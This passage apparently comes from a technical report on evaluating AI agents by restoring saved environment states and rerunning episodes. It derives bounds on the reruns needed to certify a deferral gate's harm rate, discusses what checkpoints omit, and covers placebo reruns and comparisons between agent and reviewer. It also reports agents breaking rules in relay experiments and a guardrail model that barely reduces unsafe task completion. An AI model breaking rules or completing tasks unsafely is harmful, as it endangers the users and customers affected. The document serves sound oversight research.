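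Reruns are useful only if the agent behaves after a restoration as it would have in a live run. Let q₀ be the share of episodes in which the log shows harm, m the share that remain open, and p the harm rate among the open ones. The overall harm rate is q = q₀ + m · p, and the organisation wants to show that it is below a ceiling q*. Let γ be the restoration error, the most by which restoring a state can change the probability of harm in an open episode. Restoration can therefore shift the estimated harm rate by up to m · γ.

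If m · γ is at least as large as q* − q, no number of reruns can reliably show that the gate is safe. Otherwise, Zhao and colleagues prove that the expected number of reruns is at least

kl(1 − β, α) / kl(p, p̄), where p̄ = p + (q* − q)/m − γ

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of approving an unsafe gate, β is the highest acceptable probability of failing to approve a safe one, and kl is the measure of poor fit that KL-PBD uses. The formula assumes that episodes are independent and that all open ones have the same harm rate.

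For Gate 2, q₀ is about 10%, m is 35%, p is 17%, and the ceiling is 25%. With α at 5% and β at 10%, the formula gives the following minimums for a decision about harm alone.

| Restoration error γ | Minimum expected reruns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 10 points | 36 |
| 20 points | 207 |
| More than about 26 points | No number is enough |

A live test that didn't use the log would need at least 96 episodes on average. Reruns need fewer if restoration is good, but as restoration gets worse, they lose this advantage well before they become useless. For a gate whose true harm rate is just below the ceiling, even a small restoration error would prevent a decision.

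An operator can't determine γ from a comparison with live runs, because errors in different episodes may cancel out. In this experiment, the restored files matched the saved ones in all 3,961 reruns, but the check covered only files. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, all ten attempts to restore a later step failed the checks.

### What a saved state leaves out

*Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from failures during agent training, divides an agent's environment into files, running programs and outside systems. The sandbox prevents the agent from changing outside systems, so the system needs to restore only files and running programs. It avoids repeating the agent's earlier actions to rebuild a state, because many actions have a further effect when repeated. For example, repeating a command that adds a row to a table would add another row.

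Many tools save less than this. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that LangGraph and LangChain, two frameworks for building agents, save only the agent's own state and can't undo what its commands did to the operating system. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, saves the working files and the transcript but no running programs, and takes about 10 seconds on average to restore a state. *SPROUT* (2026) makes a similar approach safer by banning background processes, so that everything the agent needs for its next turn is either on disk or in its context.

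Saving the running programs still doesn't preserve their connections to outside services. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves whole environments, including a browser's memory, but has to close existing network connections when it restores them. It compares observations and task results before and after restoration, but according to the paper, this comparison can't guarantee the same future behaviour when outside services are involved.

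The agent's context also has to match its environment. Otherwise the agent might look for a file that it wrote earlier but that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both to the same point and takes the agent's earlier outputs from the log instead of generating them again. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives examples of mistakes that computer-use agents make after imperfect restoration.

Zhao and colleagues measured how an agent's rate of rule-breaking changes when it is tested without the files it inherited from another agent. One agent worked on a task for up to seven steps, and a second agent then took over its files. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of these relays. It broke them in 17.8% of runs when tested alone with fresh files, but in about 11.8% when started from a saved copy of the first agent's files.

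A sandbox can't withdraw an email someone has read, recover money someone has spent or return a live service to last week's state. If the refund agent has told a customer that a claim looks weak, restoring the shop's database doesn't change what the customer knows. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) notes the same problem for agents that use the web, because remote sites keep part of the state on their own servers.

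An operator can simulate the outside party. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, has a simulated user respond to each new continuation instead of reusing the recorded replies, which might answer messages the agent no longer sends. Simulation gives a direct estimate, which the operator should correct with some randomly chosen live cases where the risk allows.

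Few replay methods come with evidence that their restored runs resemble live ones. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports that *Causal Agent Replay* was validated only on two synthetic models, with no comparison of live and restored runs. REFLECT, which inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation, has no reported measure of replay fidelity. The live comparisons by Zhao and colleagues are stronger evidence, but they cover only a coding sandbox and a simulated airline.

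### Comparing an agent and a reviewer from the same state

Saved states could in principle supply both kinds of outcome missing from a deferral log. The operator can restore a deferred case in a sandbox and run the agent's proposal, or restore an executed case and give it to a reviewer.

A fair comparison reruns both choices. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agents' failures, restores the state before a suspect step, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue five times. It also reruns the original action five times from the same state, as a placebo. The effect of the substitution is

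(share of successes with the new action) − (share of successes with the original action)

Suppose an agent failed at a task in the logged run, and four of five reruns with a reviewer's choice succeed. Comparing these reruns with the log suggests that the reviewer's choice raised the success rate from 0 to 80%. But if three of five reruns with the agent's own choice also succeed, the estimated effect is only 20 percentage points. The agent was partly unlucky the first time, and restarting it may also have helped.

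Without this placebo, an evaluator can attribute too much to the change. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, keeps the logged steps before that point and reruns the rest. It attributes every later difference to the deletion, which is correct only if the agent would otherwise have repeated the log exactly.

Five reruns are too few to judge a single episode. In the example, the standard error of the 20-point difference is about 28 points, so an operator would have to average over many episodes. *RippleCP* reports that the difference between two coding runs from the same state can change sign when the runs are repeated. It repeats unstable comparisons and keeps the contradictory results, because discarding them would bias the average.

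Existing work with human reviewers covers only parts of such an experiment. The debugging tool in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* lets people return a team of agents to an earlier point, edit a message and continue. People use the tool to find and repair faults, so it doesn't measure how well a reviewer handles an ordinary case. For *Sentry* (2026), a system that helps agents recover from failures, two reviewers judged 200 recorded excerpts. They agreed on whether the agent needed help in 94.5% of them, but nobody reran those cases with the help the reviewers recommended.

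*OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) is a benchmark of 324 proposed computer actions, also labeled by people. The best guardrail model matched 79.9% of the labels. But when the researchers used it in 45 full tasks, the share the agent completed unsafely fell only from 37.8% to 33.3%, a difference of two tasks. Accurate judgments of single actions are therefore weak evidence that whole episodes will be safe.

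None of these studies gives a reviewer a restored case under normal working conditions and then runs the case to the end. An operator could try this by restoring a random sample of executed cases in a copy of its systems and mixing them into the reviewers' usual queue. But reviewers who can phone the customer would soon notice which cases are copies.

Like asking experts about old cases, this would suit the invoice agent better than the refund agent. It would also suit coding agents, because the operator can run the same tests on the reviewer's version and the agent's.
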